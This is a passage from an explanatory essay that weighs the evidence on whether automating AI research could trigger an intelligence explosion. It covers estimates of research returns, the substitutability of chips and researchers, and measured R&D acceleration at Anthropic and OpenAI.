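If software and research have been growing steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Both rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency in the first stage of training grows 2.5-fold or threefold a year, and one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole of AI development. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If research input triples every year, those efficiency figures give

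- r = 0.83 for 2.5-fold growth in efficiency,
- r = 1 for threefold growth,
- r = 2.1 for tenfold growth.

The published estimates therefore allow either answer.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, allowed for this uncertainty in 2025 by using a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They also assumed that r falls as software approaches its limits. From these assumptions, they estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

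In 2024, Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, surveyed ways of estimating the same quantity, working with Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Whitfill and Wu summarise the survey as finding that the return could be high enough for an intelligence explosion, though the evidence is imperfect and mixed.

In a different calculation, Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the current gain at around 9 per cent a point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up. The index has lately risen about 14 points a year, so research productivity would grow about sevenfold a year at the threshold, compared with a little over threefold at 9 per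 cent a point. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the gain per point has been rising, so it may pass the threshold before long.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

The table for r assumed that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

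The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace another. When σ is close to 0, research needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions, just as every bicycle needs two wheels. When σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage of chips. The next table assumes that chips and researchers matter equally at the start, and that only the number of researchers grows.

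| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With a million times |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

If σ is below 1, software alone could cause an explosion only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that a fixed team of humans could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, so whether software alone could cause an explosion depends heavily on σ.

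The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and researchers, comes from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond to a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computation by using more than 1 per cent more of it per employee, σ is above 1. The estimate was 2.58, which means that computation and researchers replace each other easily.

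The other model changes one assumption. A company that trains models ten times larger may need ten times as much computation to test a new idea realistically, so the input in this model is the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. The estimate is −0.10, a negative value that the model doesn't allow but that is statistically indistinguishable from 0. In this model, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

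The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures include people who do no research. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always spent a third as much computation on research as on training its models. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the estimate for large experiments. Even the optimistic estimate fell to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated the price of computation differently.

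Clever researchers may need fewer large experiments. If they can predict whether an idea will work from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one large test. This helps an explosion only if the AIs keep getting better at such predictions, because a fixed reduction in the compute per test doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. Some evidence also suggests that small tests mislead. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts software progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so some improvements help much less at small scale.

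People can also be a bottleneck. If AI does 90 per cent of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the project goes only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two effects of better software: it lets each chip do more research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When the tasks depend on one another, running more AIs soon stops helping unless the human share keeps shrinking. The paper also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, but not for shortages of chips for training and experiments.

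Chips won't necessarily stay scarce, because a company with a better AI earns more and can buy more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback adds to the feedback from software, so progress could accelerate even if r is below 1. The hardware feedback is slower, though, and limits on electricity, capital or economic growth may hold it back.

### The pace at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

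The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. Scores on many of the tests are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress harder to measure.

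METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Training computation had not been growing faster than before, which makes AI's help a more likely explanation. But a similar acceleration happened before AI agents could do much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the growth rate of its capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason before answering. A good new idea can double the pace of progress for a while, whether it comes from people or AI.

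Employees reported much larger effects in informal polls. Those using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the models are improving only twice as fast, either the employees are overestimating or most of the extra work isn't turning into progress. Employees may be waiting for experiments, or doing tasks that weren't worth doing before. A more objective figure is that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that each researcher's output had more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

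METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this very seriously and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR was less sure, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in. Outsiders can't check METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

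### The pace at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

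Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over to agents. The researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. A few who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said they had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

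More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. OpenAI's median researcher made $2,400 worth of agent use a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September, but nothing suggests that the models improved 62 per cent faster. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, while Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14. OpenAI's figure is 17 per cent higher, but the two cover different periods.

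One of OpenAI's surveys bears on whether agents can replace chips. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep their agents for three months. This suggests that researchers think the agents are worth a lot of hardware today, but they might answer differently after losing 90 per cent of that hardware. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that the company's September report said computing power could matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

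None of this refutes Erdil's main argument for slower progress. In 2025 he pointed out that software had always improved alongside rapid growth in computing power, so its past record doesn't show what researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Anthropic's training computation kept growing, though perhaps no faster than before, and no company has stopped buying chips to test what its AIs could do without more of them. But METR's results make it harder to argue that AI's help is too limited to matter, or that diminishing returns have already cancelled it out.

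### Why these numbers don't measure computational complexity

Complexity theory applies to exactly defined problems, but "design a better AI" has no input size n and no agreed test for a correct answer. The estimates of r and σ come from payrolls, chip prices and test scores, so they describe how productive particular companies have been with the methods they used.

A low r could have many causes besides hard problems, such as slow experiments or delays in approving them. It can even fall to zero on a problem in P, once researchers have found the best method. A high r also wouldn't show that the underlying problems are easy in the worst case. Programs for solving 3-SAT, for example, have improved enormously since the 1990s, although the problem is NP-complete.

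Matrix multiplication (multiplying tables of numbers) is an example, and it takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The number of steps it needs grows as a power of the matrices' width. OpenAI's November proof means that no human or machine can find a method that uses only arithmetic and gets that exponent below 2.25. But the theorem doesn't limit how few matrix multiplications a better-designed AI could need.
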